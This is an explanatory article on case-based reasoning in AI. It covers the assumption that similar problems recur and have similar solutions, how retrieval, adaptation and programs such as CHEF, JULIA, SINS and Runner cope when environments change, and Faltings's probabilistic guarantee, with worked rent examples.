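# The regularity assumption in case-based reasoning, and what happens when the environment stops resembling past cases

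## What case-based reasoning is and what it assumes

Case-based reasoning is an artificial intelligence method that solves a new problem by finding a similar past problem and adapting its solution. Much of the inspiration came from the study of human memory, particularly Roger Schank's work in the early 1980s on how one situation reminds a person of another. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, give the example of a physician who examines a patient, remembers someone he treated two weeks earlier, and uses that person's diagnosis and treatment to work out what to do now. They add the condition that important symptoms must have caused the reminding, rather than something like the patient's hair colour.

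Case-based reasoning makes two assumptions. An old solution helps with a new problem only if problems that look alike call for similar solutions, and storing old solutions is worthwhile only if similar problems recur. When either assumption fails, a program can keep retrieving and reusing old solutions with no outward sign that anything is wrong.

### A small case base and the cycle

A case is a stored record of a past problem with its solution and, often, its outcome. *A General Retrieval-Augmented Generation Framework for Multimodal Case-Based Reasoning Applications* (2025) represents a case as a triple (P, S, R), for problem, solution and result. The case base is the collection of cases a system can retrieve.

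A small example keeps the arithmetic easy to follow. A landlord has records of three flats, of 40, 60 and 80 square metres, with monthly rents of 800, 1,200 and 1,600. The size is the problem and the rent is the solution. Aamodt and Plaza would hardly consider these typical cases, since they expect a case to have some richness and internal structure. They would assign such bare records to instance-based reasoning, a simpler relative of case-based reasoning.

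Aamodt and Plaza divide case-based reasoning into four steps: retrieve, reuse, revise and retain. Suppose the landlord has to set the rent for a 55-square-metre flat.

Retrieval means finding the stored case or cases most similar to the new problem. The system ranks cases using a similarity measure, a rule that scores how alike two problem descriptions are. If the measure is the difference in floor area, the three flats are 15, 5 and 25 square metres away, and the 60-square-metre flat ranks first. Larger programs usually retrieve in stages. They pick out the relevant features of the new problem, collect plausible candidates, and then compare those candidates more closely.

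Reuse applies the old solution to the new problem. The crudest way is to copy it, which gives a rent of 1,200. Adaptation changes the old solution to fit the new problem, here by scaling the rent with the floor area to get 1,100. Some programs adapt the solution directly, while others store the reasoning that led to it and replay that reasoning on the new problem. Adaptation is the hard part because it requires knowing what can be changed and how. David Leake (1996) pointed out in *CBR in Context* that people often turn to cases because they lack that knowledge. Many systems in practical use only retrieve cases and leave adaptation to a person.

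Revising means testing the proposed solution and repairing it if it fails. The test usually takes place outside the program. The landlord, for example, advertises at 1,100 and waits to see whether anyone signs. Aamodt and Plaza note that a medical treatment can take from a few hours to several months to show whether it worked. They allow such a case into the case base in the meantime, as long as it is marked as unevaluated.

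Retain adds the new experience to the case base, where the very next search can find it. Failures go in as well, as warnings.

Lopez de Mantaras, McSherry and colleagues already called this description the classic model in their 2006 review, *Retrieval, reuse, revision and retention in case-based reasoning*. *Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning* (2026) still describes the same four steps, and it reports renewed interest in cases among people who build agents on large language models.

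### Leake's two tenets

Leake described case-based reasoning as resting on two tenets about the world. The first is that the world is regular, meaning that similar problems have similar solutions, so an old solution is a useful place to start. The second is that the types of problem an agent encounters tend to recur, so new solutions are worth storing because future problems will probably resemble current ones.

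Either assumption can hold without the other. Suppose every inquiry the landlord receives concerns a flat of between 40 and 80 square metres, but rents in the street depend mostly on the view, which the records leave out. The problems recur, but the nearest case is still a poor guide to the rent. Or suppose rents follow floor area exactly, but the landlord starts receiving inquiries about warehouses. The records are as reliable as before, but they contain nothing comparable to a warehouse.

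Leake and Wilson (1999) named the two halves of the regularity assumption and gave formal measures for them. Problem-solution regularity is the degree to which the cases a system judges most similar to a problem are also the most useful ones it holds. Problem-distribution regularity is the degree to which new problems fall close to problems already in the case base.

According to a review by Lopez de Mantaras and colleagues, Boi Faltings showed in 1997 that the first tenet holds on average for simple scenarios, and experience in many real domains supports it. Because the result is about averages, the nearest neighbour can still mislead on many individual problems. The review also reports that several researchers doubt a stronger claim often made alongside the tenet, that the most similar case is also the easiest to adapt.

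This tenet depends on what "similar" means. Leake adds that similar problems will have similar solutions if the problems are described in the right way, and by similar solutions he means ones that are easy to adapt. So the tenet is not only a statement about the world, but also depends partly on how somebody chose to describe the problems and partly on what the system can adapt. The street with the views, for example, is regular enough, but the description left out the view.

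Leake thought case-based reasoning could still be useful when new problems stop resembling old ones. His examples are the commentators of the 1990s who asked whether Bosnia would become another Vietnam, and a headline that called Windows 95 "Microsoft's Vietnam". He argued that as new problems become less like old ones, plain reuse gives way to more creative problem-solving. That seems right, but it also makes the method rely more on adaptation, which he described as a central open challenge for the field.

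### The agent's part in it

Leake's second tenet is about the problems that *an agent* encounters, which depend only partly on its surroundings. They also depend on what the agent is trying to do, what it is capable of, which tasks people give it, and who those people are. For example, a postman and a plumber who work on the same street build up quite different memories of it.

Whether a solution is good also depends on the goal. Leake's chapter opens with a father who asks his two-year-old son which way to turn at an intersection. The boy picks the direction they took the day before, on the way to the supermarket, and explains, "I have a memory: Buy donut." He is right if they want another doughnut, but the same memory may well lead to a wrong turn if his father is heading for the park, even though nothing in the street has changed.

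Leake tells the story as an instance of very straightforward case-based reasoning and does not draw this lesson from it. The claim that the tenets are partly about the agent is an interpretation of his words. Wilson (2001) comes close to that interpretation in *Case-Base Maintenance*, a dissertation that Leake supervised. Wilson lists changes in a system's users, task focus and environment as three things that may each force an update in how the system uses its knowledge.

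### Four kinds of change

The longer a system stays in use, the more likely it is that something it depends on will change. Wilson notes that some developers rejected case-based reasoning for certain tasks because the tasks' characteristics kept changing. Four kinds of change are worth distinguishing, and most of the examples below are adapted from Wilson's.

New kinds of problem may arise. Suppose a driver who knows one town by heart takes a delivery job in a district full of one-way streets. Her remembered routes still work in the old town, but in the new district she also has to consider the direction she travels along each street, which she could mostly ignore before.

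The environment may respond differently to the same action. For example, someone with the same income and deductions as last year might follow last year's tax return without noticing that the tax code has changed, and discover the mistake in an audit.

The goal can also change. Suppose a cook makes a spicy stir-fry that everyone has always liked, and then a housemate who is allergic to hot peppers moves in. The kitchen and the recipe are the same, but a successful dinner now has to be one the housemate can safely eat.

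Finally, the agent's own equipment may change. If the same cook buys an oven that runs hotter than the old one, a cake baked for the usual forty minutes will burn. Wilson gives the example of a scientist who builds up a library of advice on solving numerical problems with one computer, then buys another whose hardware makes some of the advice obsolete. He counts the computer as part of the environment, which is reasonable for a program that only gives advice. But it is still useful to treat equipment separately, because the owner usually knows when it was bought and can mark every earlier case, whereas a change elsewhere in the environment may be discovered only through failures.

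### Covariate shift and concept drift

Statistics and machine learning have two terms that cut across these four. Here x is the description of a problem and y is its right solution. Covariate shift is a change in which problems arrive, P(x), while the right solution to each, P(y | x), stays the same. (Covariates are the input variables.) Concept drift, in the narrower of its two common senses, is a change over time in P(y | x), so that the same problem now has a different right solution. Some authors use the term for any change in the data.

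The three flats show how different these are. Suppose inquiries start to come in for flats of 150 square metres, and the market rent is still 20 per square metre, so the right rent is 3,000. The nearest case is the 80-square-metre flat. Copying its rent gives 1,600, which is far too low, while scaling it by floor area gives the correct 3,000. Every record on file is still true, and the only question is whether an adaptation rule that was safe across a gap of 5 square metres is safe across a gap of 70.

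Suppose instead that the inquiries stay the same but rents rise by a quarter, to 25 per square metre. When someone asks about a flat of 60 square metres, the search finds a perfect match, at distance zero, and returns 1,200, but the right answer is now 1,500. The perfect match would encourage a user to trust the wrong answer. Scaling does not help, since it starts from the old rent. The record has become a stale case, meaning one that was correct when the landlord stored it but no longer is.

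Flats of similar size on the street still let for similar rents, so the street is as regular as before, but rents have changed since the past cases were recorded. Leake's first tenet doesn't specify a time, so it applies both to comparisons among current flats and to comparisons between current and past ones. A reader can easily accept it for the present and forget that the case base is a record of the past.

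Of the four everyday examples, the driver's new district is covariate shift and the tax code is concept drift. The housemate and the oven could be either, depending on what the case records. If the cook files recipes by dish alone, the right answer to "stir-fry for four" has changed since last month, which is concept drift. If she also records who is eating, dinner with the allergic housemate is a new problem, which is covariate shift, and the old recipes remain correct for the old company. Recording the oven has the same effect. Recording the year would even turn the tax code example into covariate shift, but then every new return would differ from all those on file at least in its year, and somebody would have to decide how much that difference matters.

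### Rules and trained models need regularity too

Any method that learns from the past needs the future to resemble it somehow, but methods differ in where they need the resemblance. Someone who writes a rule such as "charge 20 per square metre" commits in advance to a price for every flat the rule covers, including flats nobody has seen. A statistical model that fits a line through the three flats finds the same slope of 20 and then no longer needs the flats. Leake contrasts case-based reasoning with inductive learning methods generally, including neural networks, which keep the generalisation and discard the examples. The usual guarantees for such models assume that new problems come from the same distribution as the training examples. A case-based system waits until a problem arrives before generalising, and then relies on regularity among problems close to that one. Leake also observes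 that it has to handle only the kinds of problem that actually occur, whereas a system that generates solutions from scratch must allow for every possible problem. This saving depends on the second tenet.

The difference shows when a new record contradicts the old ones. Suppose a second 60-square-metre flat lets for 1,500. A least-squares line through all four flats now gives 1,275 for that size, a rent that neither flat fetched. The case base keeps both rents, 1,200 and 1,500, so a person can ask which is more recent. Leake counts this as an advantage of keeping the cases, since a system that blends conflicting advice into one answer hides the conflict.

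Aamodt and Plaza describe an early industrial project that moved from rules to cases. The Electric Boat Division of General Dynamics wanted help selecting and adjusting valves for ships' pipelines in situations that standard procedures did not cover. Its engineers began with a rule-based system in 1986. First tests on real problems went well, but the system soon proved brittle and hard to maintain. In 1988 they studied case-based reasoning as a replacement, and in 1990 they put a case-based system into operation, using the old rules to help structure and fill the first case base. Between December 1990 and September 1991 the company handled about 20,000 of these problems at about 10 per cent less than the earlier cost, a saving of $240,000. The saving is relative to manual procedures, so it does not measure how much better cases coped than rules would have. Less than a year of operation is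 also too short to show how the case base would perform as it aged.

Leake (1996), in *Experience, Introspection, and Expertise*, held that case-based reasoning naturally updates knowledge when circumstances change, because each novel experience becomes a new case. This is only partly true for the landlord. The flat that let for 1,500 goes on file, and the next search can find it. Aamodt and Plaza allow the retain step to modify existing cases, but Wilson describes the normal practice as storing the new case and leaving the original unchanged. So the flat that let for 1,200 also stays on file, and it matches the next 60-square-metre inquiry exactly as closely as the 1,500 flat does.

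## Early programs, 1982 to 1996: repairing failures and keeping surroundings stable

A program that only adds new cases to its memory keeps retrieving the old ones, including those that gave bad answers. The first case-based programs also changed their memory when an answer failed, an idea their designers took from Roger Schank's book *Dynamic Memory* (1982).

In Schank's theory, a person who has eaten in many restaurants builds up general expectations, such as that the bill comes after the meal. If a cashier asks him to pay first, that expectation fails, and he stores the episode at the point in his knowledge of restaurants where the failure occurred. The next time he has to pay first, the same expectation fails and he remembers the earlier visit. If this keeps happening, he forms a new expectation for places where customers pay at the counter. The failed expectation therefore leads him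 to the relevant old case and shows which piece of general knowledge needs revising. Later programs explicitly checked outcomes against expectations.

Reminding can also cross from one subject to another. Schank proposed memory structures called Thematic Organization Packages, which link episodes that share a pattern of goals and plans, even if their surface details differ. Such a structure would explain why *West Side Story* reminds people of *Romeo and Juliet*.

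The theory leaves a gap for outdated cases, because it makes learning depend on an expectation failing visibly. If the landlord from the earlier example charges 1,200 for a flat now worth 1,500, the flat lets within a day, as he expected, and nothing prompts him to revise his records. If he had asked too much, the flat would have stayed empty and he would have noticed the error.

### CHEF and the soggy broccoli

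Kristian Hammond's program CHEF, which he described in 1986 and in a 1989 book, creates recipes by altering ones it already holds. In its best-known example, the request is for a stir-fry of beef and broccoli. CHEF retrieves its recipe for beef with green beans, because that meets most of the request, and substitutes broccoli for the beans. It keeps the step of stir-frying the meat and the vegetable together.

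A simulator then uses rules about the effects of each cooking step to predict what the recipe would produce. The broccoli comes out soggy, but the dish calls for crisp broccoli.

CHEF traces the fault backwards through the same causal rules. Frying beef gives off liquid, the liquid collects in the pan, and broccoli that cooks in liquid loses its crispness. In abstract terms, a side effect of one step destroys a condition that a simultaneous step needs. CHEF uses this description, which doesn't mention food, to look up general repair strategies, as with Schank's cross-subject structures. One strategy is to split the step in two, so the new recipe has the cook fry the beef and the broccoli separately and combine them at the end.

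CHEF stores the repaired recipe under both the goals it satisfies and the problem it avoids. The explanation of the failure also identifies which features of the request caused it: a meat, a vegetable that should stay crisp, and the decision to stir-fry them. When someone later asks for chicken with snow peas, CHEF predicts soggy snow peas before choosing a recipe, adds avoiding that problem to its goals, and starts from the repaired beef and broccoli recipe. A program that stored only the names of the ingredients would not have predicted the problem, because both ingredients are different.

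Hammond (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning for Deployment Transportation Planning*, divides the general design of a case-based planner into seven modules. An anticipator predicts problems from past failures, a retriever finds an old plan, and a modifier changes it to meet the remaining goals. A projector predicts the outcome from cases indexed by their solutions, and a storer files the new plan. If the plan fails, a repairer explains and fixes the failure, and an assigner uses the explanation to decide which features should predict the problem in future. Hammond adds that a case-based planner uses its knowledge of the effects of actions to explain why plans failed, whereas a conventional planner would use it to build plans from scratch.

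This means that CHEF still needs a fair amount of causal knowledge, but it needs it at the moment of failure. Without a rule that meat gives off liquid, it could still record that beef with broccoli turned out badly and avoid that pair. But it could not tell whether the beef, the broccoli, the pan or the cooking time was to blame, so it could not warn about chicken with snow peas. It might even stop using broccoli altogether.

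CHEF's simulated kitchen somewhat obscures this weakness. The program explains failures using the same rules that its simulator used to produce them, so an explanation is always available. A cook in a real kitchen can see that the broccoli is soggy but isn't given the reasons.

Hammond also describes Roentgen, a program for planning radiation treatment of tumours in the chest, which needs less causal analysis. It starts from an archive of 165 treatment plans created by hospital staff. After fitting an old plan to a new patient, the program checks the resulting dose for flaws, such as too little radiation in the tumour or too much in the spinal cord. It then searches a second case base, which holds past repairs, for one with similar flaws, a similar plan and a patient of similar shape. The retrieved repair is a series of adjustments, such as rotating a beam slightly or changing its energy.

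Roentgen can therefore fix a plan without working out why the adjustment helps. It still needs reliable information about the dose and a set of repairs that worked in patients with similar bodies. Hammond considered the approach feasible but had not yet run a formal clinical evaluation, and his group had tuned retrieval on 15 patients from the same archive. The repairs in the second case base also came from those patients, so it is unclear how well they would work for others.

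### A failed case as a warning

CHEF tries to predict problems before it starts to plan. Kolodner (1987), in *Capitalizing on Failure Through Case Based Inference*, wanted a program to use an old failure at whatever point in its reasoning the failure came up. Her examples are settling disputes and planning menus.

In one example, a mediator has to settle a quarrel over an avocado and must first work out why each person wants it. A mediator who recalls a case in which two children both wanted to eat a candy bar infers that both people want to eat the avocado, checks that nothing known about them contradicts this, and carries on. But the mediator might instead recall a case in which two sisters wanted the same orange. The mediator in that case had assumed that both sisters meant to eat it and had proposed cutting it in half. This failed because one sister wanted the peel for a cake, so the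 mediator then gave her the peel and the other sister the fruit.

Kolodner stores the two attempts as separate cases, with a pointer from the first to the second. The failed case holds the mistaken description of the quarrel, the proposal, the sisters' reaction and an analysis of what went wrong. If the mediator retrieves the successful attempt, it gets a good division at once but no warning of a possible problem. Retrieving the failed attempt makes it check first whether an avocado, too, has parts with different uses. An avocado has a seed that one could plant, though Kolodner concedes that people rarely do. The mediator can ask the two people which part they want, or decide that only the fruit is worth considering. It seems right that a single failure should prompt this check without deciding the answer.

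The warning's usefulness depends on the analysis stored with it. If the record shows only that the mediator had the wrong goal in mind, the mediator can only search for another goal that goes with avocados. If it shows that the mediator treated the orange as a single thing when its parts had separate uses, the mediator can look next at the parts of the avocado. Kolodner recommends tracing a mistake to a point where the reasoner could have corrected it.

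When the cause of the old failure is unknown, Kolodner's method uses a weaker check: whether the conditions that justified each decision in the old case hold again. The mediator inferred that the sisters wanted to eat the orange because eating is the usual use of an orange. Eating is also the usual use of an avocado, so the mediator could make the same mistake again. The better inference rested on the orange having parts with separate uses, and the avocado has those as well. Both inferences therefore apply, and the check gives no basis for choosing between them. Kolodner calls this sort of check in a sense "superstitious" because it has no causal explanation behind it. An unexplained failure is less disabling here than in CHEF, where all learning depends on the explanation, but the check provides only a reason to be careful.

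The old failure may also concern a different decision from the one at hand. Kolodner imagines a mediator who is trying to classify the dispute between Panama and the United States over the Canal Zone and retrieves the case of Israel and Egypt's quarrel over the Sinai. In that case, the mediator had first treated the quarrel as one over land and suggested splitting the Sinai down the middle, which both countries rejected. The mistake came at an earlier step, when the mediator did not ask what each side wanted. Israel wanted military control for its security, and Egypt wanted the land itself for its national integrity. The mediator should therefore work out the goals of Panama and the United States before classifying the canal dispute.

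### JULIA's dinner

Kolodner's group built the procedure into JULIA, a program that helps a caterer design a meal. In the session she reproduces, a user who is having her research group to dinner asks for Mexican food. JULIA suggests chili. When the user agrees, JULIA retrieves the case of an earlier chili dinner that left some guests unsatisfied because they did not eat spicy food.

According to the analysis stored with that dinner, the meal failed because information was missing, so JULIA asks the user whether anyone dislikes spicy food. Three guests do. JULIA withdraws the chili. Because its memory classes Mexican cuisine as spicy, it also withdraws the cuisine and asks for another. The user picks Italian. When JULIA considers lasagne, it retrieves the case of a second failed dinner, where vegetarians had nothing to eat, and proposes a meatless version.

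The failed chili dinner rules out a dish and also shows that the user's description of her dinner left out what the guests would eat. Leake's first tenet depends on such descriptions, and well-analysed failures in the case base give a program one way to improve them while it is working. However, the program can only ask about omissions that have already caused a dinner to fail, so it would miss an allergy that no earlier guest had.

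To change a plan partway through, JULIA has to keep track of which decisions depend on which others, so that dropping Mexican food reopens the choice of main course. Kolodner did not think the standard programs for tracking such dependencies were adequate, because they withdraw whatever has become inconsistent, whereas a planner is often better off satisfying the constraint in some other way. CHEF avoids having to change a plan partway through by checking for possible failures at the outset, but Kolodner points out that it cannot then avoid a mistake that nobody could foresee until late in the planning. She compares both programs with Jaime Carbonell's approach, which stores similar problems as branches of a shared sequence of reasoning steps. A planner following such a sequence has all the relevant past decisions available at each branch and never has to go back, but it can draw only on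 cases that began the same way, even if others are similar in some different respect.

Kolodner's evidence is a worked session, which shows that the procedure runs but not how often its warnings would be justified. Each warning requires extra reasoning and perhaps a question to the user, so a caterer with ten years of complaints on file might have to answer many unnecessary questions about what her guests will eat.

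### Robots that adjust their cases as they move

Because a robot steering between obstacles has no time to work out what caused its mistakes, the method in *Continuous Case-Based Reasoning* (Ram and Santamaria, 1993) does without causal explanations. It revises its cases continually while the robot is moving.

The robot's basic controller works without a plan, combining simple behaviours such as heading for the goal and steering away from obstacles. Each behaviour has settings that determine how strongly it affects the robot's movement. A strong obstacle-avoidance setting keeps the robot safe but may stop it from going through a gap, while a weak one lets it squeeze through and take a more direct path. Designers traditionally fixed these settings in advance, but Ram and Santamaria use cases to change them as the robot moves.

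Their group's first program, ACBARR, had a fixed library of hand-written cases. Each case covered a type of surroundings and recommended a set of behaviours, limits for their settings, and ways of adjusting the settings within those limits. In open ground the robot gradually sped up and gave obstacles less weight, and in clutter it slowed down. If the robot came out of a wood into a meadow, the program switched to a different case instead of adjusting the settings gradually.

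The second program, SINS, learns its own cases. Each case contains short histories of the sensor readings and the settings that went with them. To retrieve a case, the program slides the stored history along the recent one to find the best alignment and computes the mean squared difference between the two. A made-up example shows why the history matters. Suppose the last three readings of obstacle density are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The mean squared difference is (0 + 0.01 + 0.04)/3, or about 0.017, for a case with readings of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and about 0.107 for a case with readings of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The second case has the same average density as the current readings, but it records the robot leaving obstacles behind when it is now heading into them.

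SINS then moves the robot's settings towards those in the best case, by an amount that depends on how good the match is. Next it compares this match with those from earlier uses of the same case to decide what to do with the case. If the present match is better, SINS shifts the case towards the current situation, assuming that both are instances of the same regularity. If the match is somewhat worse, SINS leaves the case alone to avoid moving it away from the regularity it was approaching. If the match is very bad, SINS starts a new case.

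This learning rule rewards the quality of the match and, as described, does not take into account whether the robot reached its goal any sooner. Match quality should still reflect changes in the surroundings, because a case records how readings develop over time. If the surroundings began to respond differently to the same settings, the readings should soon depart from the stored history and the match should get worse. But a case that predicts the readings well and recommends mediocre settings could presumably stay in use for a long time.

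After many revisions, a case is a blend of several experiences. Ram and Santamaria call this a virtual case, an experience the robot could well have had but perhaps never did. The original experiences are no longer available to compare, whereas the landlord's two conflicting rents for the same size of flat both stay on file. They acknowledge that the cases in SINS are hard to interpret.

They tested both programs in extensive simulations, in surroundings that ranged from open to highly cluttered and included box canyons, which are dead ends that tend to trap a robot with no memory. They report that ACBARR performed well in environments new to it and got through several difficult ones where traditional reactive robots do poorly. They also report that SINS did well on the number of navigation problems solved and the quality of its paths. They do not say how large the improvements were, and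 refer readers to companion papers for the figures.

Ram and Santamaria state three assumptions explicitly. The same action in the same conditions has to produce the same outcome, or one that drifts much more slowly than the robot makes decisions. A small change in the action has to produce a small change in the outcome. Future situations have to be mostly similar to past ones. These assumptions are close to the two tenets that Leake formulated three years later. Under them, an unfamiliar terrain is a new arrangement of obstacles that still affect the robot in the same way, so the tests examined how the robot handled covariate shift. Ice on the ground or a worn wheel would test something different, because the same action could then have a different outcome. Ram and Santamaria expected that SINS would have to find a new equilibrium with its surroundings after a drastic change, and they thought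 its cases were general enough to cope in the meantime. But they capped the number of cases because retrieval took a lot of computation, and a robot that has filled its quota in one kind of terrain has less room to learn another.

### Agents that keep their surroundings regular

CHEF, JULIA and SINS all change their memories to suit the world. Hammond began to argue in 1990 that an agent can also change the world to suit its memory. In *Learning and Enforcement*, Hammond (1990) observes that people imposed much of the regularity that looks natural, often to make their own learning and planning easier. In *Stabilizing Environments to Facilitate Planning and Activity*, Hammond and Converse (1991) argue that an agent that stays in one place for a long time can create and maintain the regularities it relies on, without waiting to discover them.

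Converse and Hammond (1992), in *Preconditions and Appropriateness Conditions*, explain why this should help an agent that reuses old plans. The conditions a plan needs in order to work are practically endless. Making buttered toast requires bread, butter, a knife and a working toaster, but also an electricity supply, the usual conduction of heat, and gravity. Nobody runs through such a list before breakfast. A sensible agent considers a handful of conditions and treats the rest in other ways:

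| What the agent does about a condition | Example from making toast |
|---|---|
| Assumes it, because it always holds | Gravity |
| Assumes it, because the agent keeps it true | Electricity, as long as someone pays the bill |
| Checks it before starting | Butter in the refrigerator |
| Relies on what it already knows | Bread, after a recent shopping trip |
| Puts it right along the way | A toaster with its plug out |

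A toaster won't work in a home where nobody pays the electricity bill, but hardly anyone thinks about the bill while making toast, because a separate habit takes care of it. Every plan that uses electricity can therefore leave out the condition that the bill is paid, so a case-based planner can safely reuse an old plan after checking fewer conditions.

The agent learns from experience which conditions deserve this treatment. Converse and Hammond suggest that it keep statistics on its checks and drop those that always succeed. If a plan fails because a condition for one of its steps was false, the agent should start checking that condition before it begins the plan. If a condition is often false when the agent needs the plan, and the agent can control it, the agent should consider a separate plan to keep the condition true. Repeated failure may therefore lead the agent to change its surroundings,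 whereas CHEF responds to a failure by changing the recipe.

Hammond and Converse developed these ideas in Runner, a program that makes coffee and breakfast in a simulated kitchen using a small set of hand-written plans. Standing goals, which Hammond calls policies, prompt it to act. One policy might be to have coffee at certain times of day. When Runner recognises that it is morning, the policy produces a goal of having coffee, and that goal activates the stored plan for making it if Runner is at home. If Runner cannot satisfy a goal yet, it stores the goal with a description of circumstances that would help, so that a goal of having eggs becomes active again when Runner is in a grocery store.

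Other policies on his list are that glasses should be in the cupboard and that the agent should always have money on hand. The coffee policy fixes a time, the glasses policy fixes a place, and the money policy maintains a supply that runs down. Hammond's 1990 paper sorts stability into classes and pairs each class with strategies for increasing it. Together, the three policies support both of Leake's tenets, because a fixed place or a reliable supply mainly helps an old plan work again, while a fixed routine helps the same problem recur.

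*The Intelligent Use of Space* (Kirsh, 1995) makes a similar argument about human activity. It classifies the ways people arrange the things around them to simplify choices, make things easier to perceive and reduce mental work.

In *The Stabilization of Environments*, Hammond, Converse and Grass (1995) present stabilisation as a third way of fitting an agent to its environment, besides designing the agent for one particular place and enabling it to learn. Their program FixPoint improves its performance over time by stabilising its surroundings.

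### When enforcement pays, and when it fails

The most obvious limit is that an agent can only stabilise what it controls, a condition that Converse and Hammond include in their own rule. The landlord can keep his records in order but can't keep rents from changing. The cook could have prevented one of the changes described in the previous section by keeping her old oven, but nobody could have stopped the tax code from changing. Stabilisation therefore works best for an agent in its own kitchen and worst for one whose cases are about markets, laws or other people's preferences.

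Enforcement also takes work. Suppose someone drinks ten glasses of water a day, and half the time would find no clean glass and have to spend two minutes washing one. That adds up to ten minutes a day, so a routine that keeps the cupboard full is worth having if it takes five minutes a day. A fish kettle used once a year isn't worth a routine. Hammond also notes that the more standard the surroundings are, the less flexible a plan has to be. An agent can put its effort into keeping its surroundings tidy or into making plans that cope with a mess, and the better choice depends on how often the same plan comes up.

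Enforcement is harder when other people share the kitchen. It saves effort by letting the agent skip checks, so an agent that has always kept the glasses in the cupboard will not look before it starts. If a new housemate moves them, the agent finds out in the middle of the plan. Converse and Hammond point out that many kitchen tasks leave the agent worse off half-finished than never begun, since milk left out of the refrigerator turns sour. Under their rule for failed plans, the agent starts checking for the glasses again after the failure, but by then at least one plan has been spoiled, and the agent must spend effort on the check from then on.

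An agent that keeps its surroundings stable may also be badly prepared when something else disrupts them. Its case base records what has happened to it, so the more stable its surroundings have been, the fewer cases it has of handling disruptions. An agent in a well-run kitchen, for example, will have few cases involving missing glasses or power cuts.

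## How retrieval and adaptation rely on regularity

An agent that can't stabilise its surroundings has to work out which old case still helps with a new problem, and what to change in it. Both steps depend on assumptions about regularity, even if the system's builders never wrote those assumptions down.

### What a similarity measure predicts

Many systems describe each case by a list of features. According to Lopez de Mantaras and colleagues, they usually score each feature separately and then take a weighted average:

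sim(q, c) = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here q is the new problem, c is a stored case, s₁ is their similarity on the first feature, typically between 0 and 1, and w₁ is that feature's weight. An expert or a user can set the weights, or the system can learn them. The system then retrieves the k cases with the highest scores, or only the nearest neighbour if k is 1.

Suppose the landlord starts recording whether a flat has a view. The 60-square-metre flat on file has none, the 80-square-metre flat has one, and someone asks about a 60-square-metre flat with a view. He scores floor area as 1 minus the difference in square metres divided by 40, and the view as 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The smaller flat scores 1 for area and 0 for the view, while the larger one scores 0.5 and 1. If area has three times the weight of the view, the smaller flat is the closer match, at 0.75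 to 0.625. With equal weights, the larger flat is closer, at 0.75 to 0.5.

Choosing the weights therefore means predicting which old rent will be more useful. Giving area three times the weight means assuming that a missing view affects the rent less than an extra 20 square metres does. Leaving the view out, as the original records did, gives it a weight of zero. Either assumption may be wrong, and the calculation will still produce a result if it is.

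Usefulness also depends on the purpose. In *CBR in Context*, Leake notes that a planner might need the plan that is most reliable, quickest to carry out, quickest to produce, or even most novel. One fixed set of weights may not suit all of these goals.

The formula also can't detect when no stored case is relevant, because some case always has the highest score. An inquiry about a 150-square-metre flat retrieves the 80-square-metre one, as would an inquiry about an aircraft hangar. Retrieving more cases doesn't help, since the average rent of all three flats is 1,200, which is even less plausible for 150 square metres than 1,600. Lopez de Mantaras and colleagues mention that a system can instead retrieve only cases whose similarity exceeds a fixed threshold. Such a search can return no cases, but someone has to choose the threshold in advance.

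### Similar solutions on average

Faltings (1997) proves in *Probabilistic indexing for case-based prediction* that similar problems have similar solutions on average, whatever the probability distributions involved. He also derives a similarity measure, match weight, from his analysis. A system can often compute a lower bound on match weight, and Faltings reports how such bounds performed in a simple example.

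A simplified calculation illustrates how a guarantee can hold for every distribution. Suppose half the flats in a city have a balcony, and every rent is either high or low. Rents are high for 40 per cent of the flats with a balcony and 10 per cent of those without. If the landlord predicts each new flat's rent by copying a random record, he will be right 62.5 per cent of the time. If he copies a random record of a flat that also has, or also lacks, a balcony, he will be right 67 per cent of the time.

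The general form of the comparison is

Σ P(f) Σ P(s | f)² ≥ Σ P(s)²

where P(f) is the share of problems with feature value f, P(s) is the share with solution s, and P(s | f) is the share with solution s among problems with value f. The outer sum on the left runs over feature values, and the other two sums run over solutions. The left side is the chance of copying the right solution from a matching case, and the right side is the chance of copying it from a random one. Because P(s) is the average of P(s | f) over all problems, and the average of squares is never less than the square of the average, matching cannot do worse overall.

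This guarantee is weak. If balconies had nothing to do with rent, a matching record would be right no more often than a random one. Matching can even make predictions worse for a whole class of problems. For flats with a balcony, a matching record is right 52 per cent of the time and a random one 55 per cent, because most of these flats have low rents and low rents are even more common in the records as a whole. The overall gain comes entirely from flats without a balcony.

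The calculation also assumes that the old and new flats come from the same distribution. Its guarantee holds whatever that distribution is, but does not cover a change from one distribution to another. Suppose a motorway opens beside the balconies and the percentages swap, so that rents are now high for 10 per cent of flats with a balcony and 40 per cent of those without. Old records that match on the balcony are now right only 58 per cent of the time, while randomly chosen old records are still right 62.5 per cent of the time.

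Anthony and Ratsaby's *A probabilistic approach to case-based inference*, written after Faltings, still describes the idea that similar problems have similar solutions as a hypothesis and a heuristic. Single predictions usually come with no indication of how far to trust them, so the method in Hüllermeier's *Instance-Based Prediction with Guaranteed Confidence* returns a set of values that contains the right answer with high probability. A set of possible rents would at least show the landlord how uncertain the estimate is, though the method uses a formal model of the same hypothesis.

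### Ranking cases by how easily they adapt

Faltings's version of the assumption is about problems that have the same solution. A system that can adapt solutions can also use a case with a different solution, if the difference is easy to repair. *Linking Adaptation and Similarity Learning* (Leake, Kinley and Wilson, 1996) argues that the real goal of judging similarity is to find the case that will be easiest to adapt.

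Leake and colleagues give the example of a disaster planner that at first treats the location of a disaster as unimportant. It then struggles to adapt a small town's response plan for a big city because it has to arrange a large-scale evacuation. From then on, it should give location more weight. They also cite a study of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, in which novices judged how similar two positions were by their shared surface features, while experts judged by how many moves each position needed to reach the goal.

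*Experiments on Adaptation-Guided Retrieval in Case-Based Design* (Smyth and Keane, 1995) presents a method that retrieves cases according to how easily they can be adapted. The system, Déjà Vu, writes control programs for vehicles that carry coils of steel around a mill. Its adaptation knowledge consists of specialists and strategies. A specialist makes one local change to a program, such as converting a vehicle's movement from one speed to two. A strategy repairs conflicts that such changes cause elsewhere in the program.

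Adaptation-guided retrieval uses this knowledge before any adaptation takes place:

1. It discards cases that the specialists cannot adapt to any part of the new problem.
2. It matches the features of each remaining case to those of the new problem, accepting only matches that a specialist supports. It drops any case that leaves part of the problem uncovered and estimates how much work the specialists would have to do on the rest.
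3. It finds the strategies that each case would need, estimates how much change their repairs involve, and chooses the case with the lowest combined cost.

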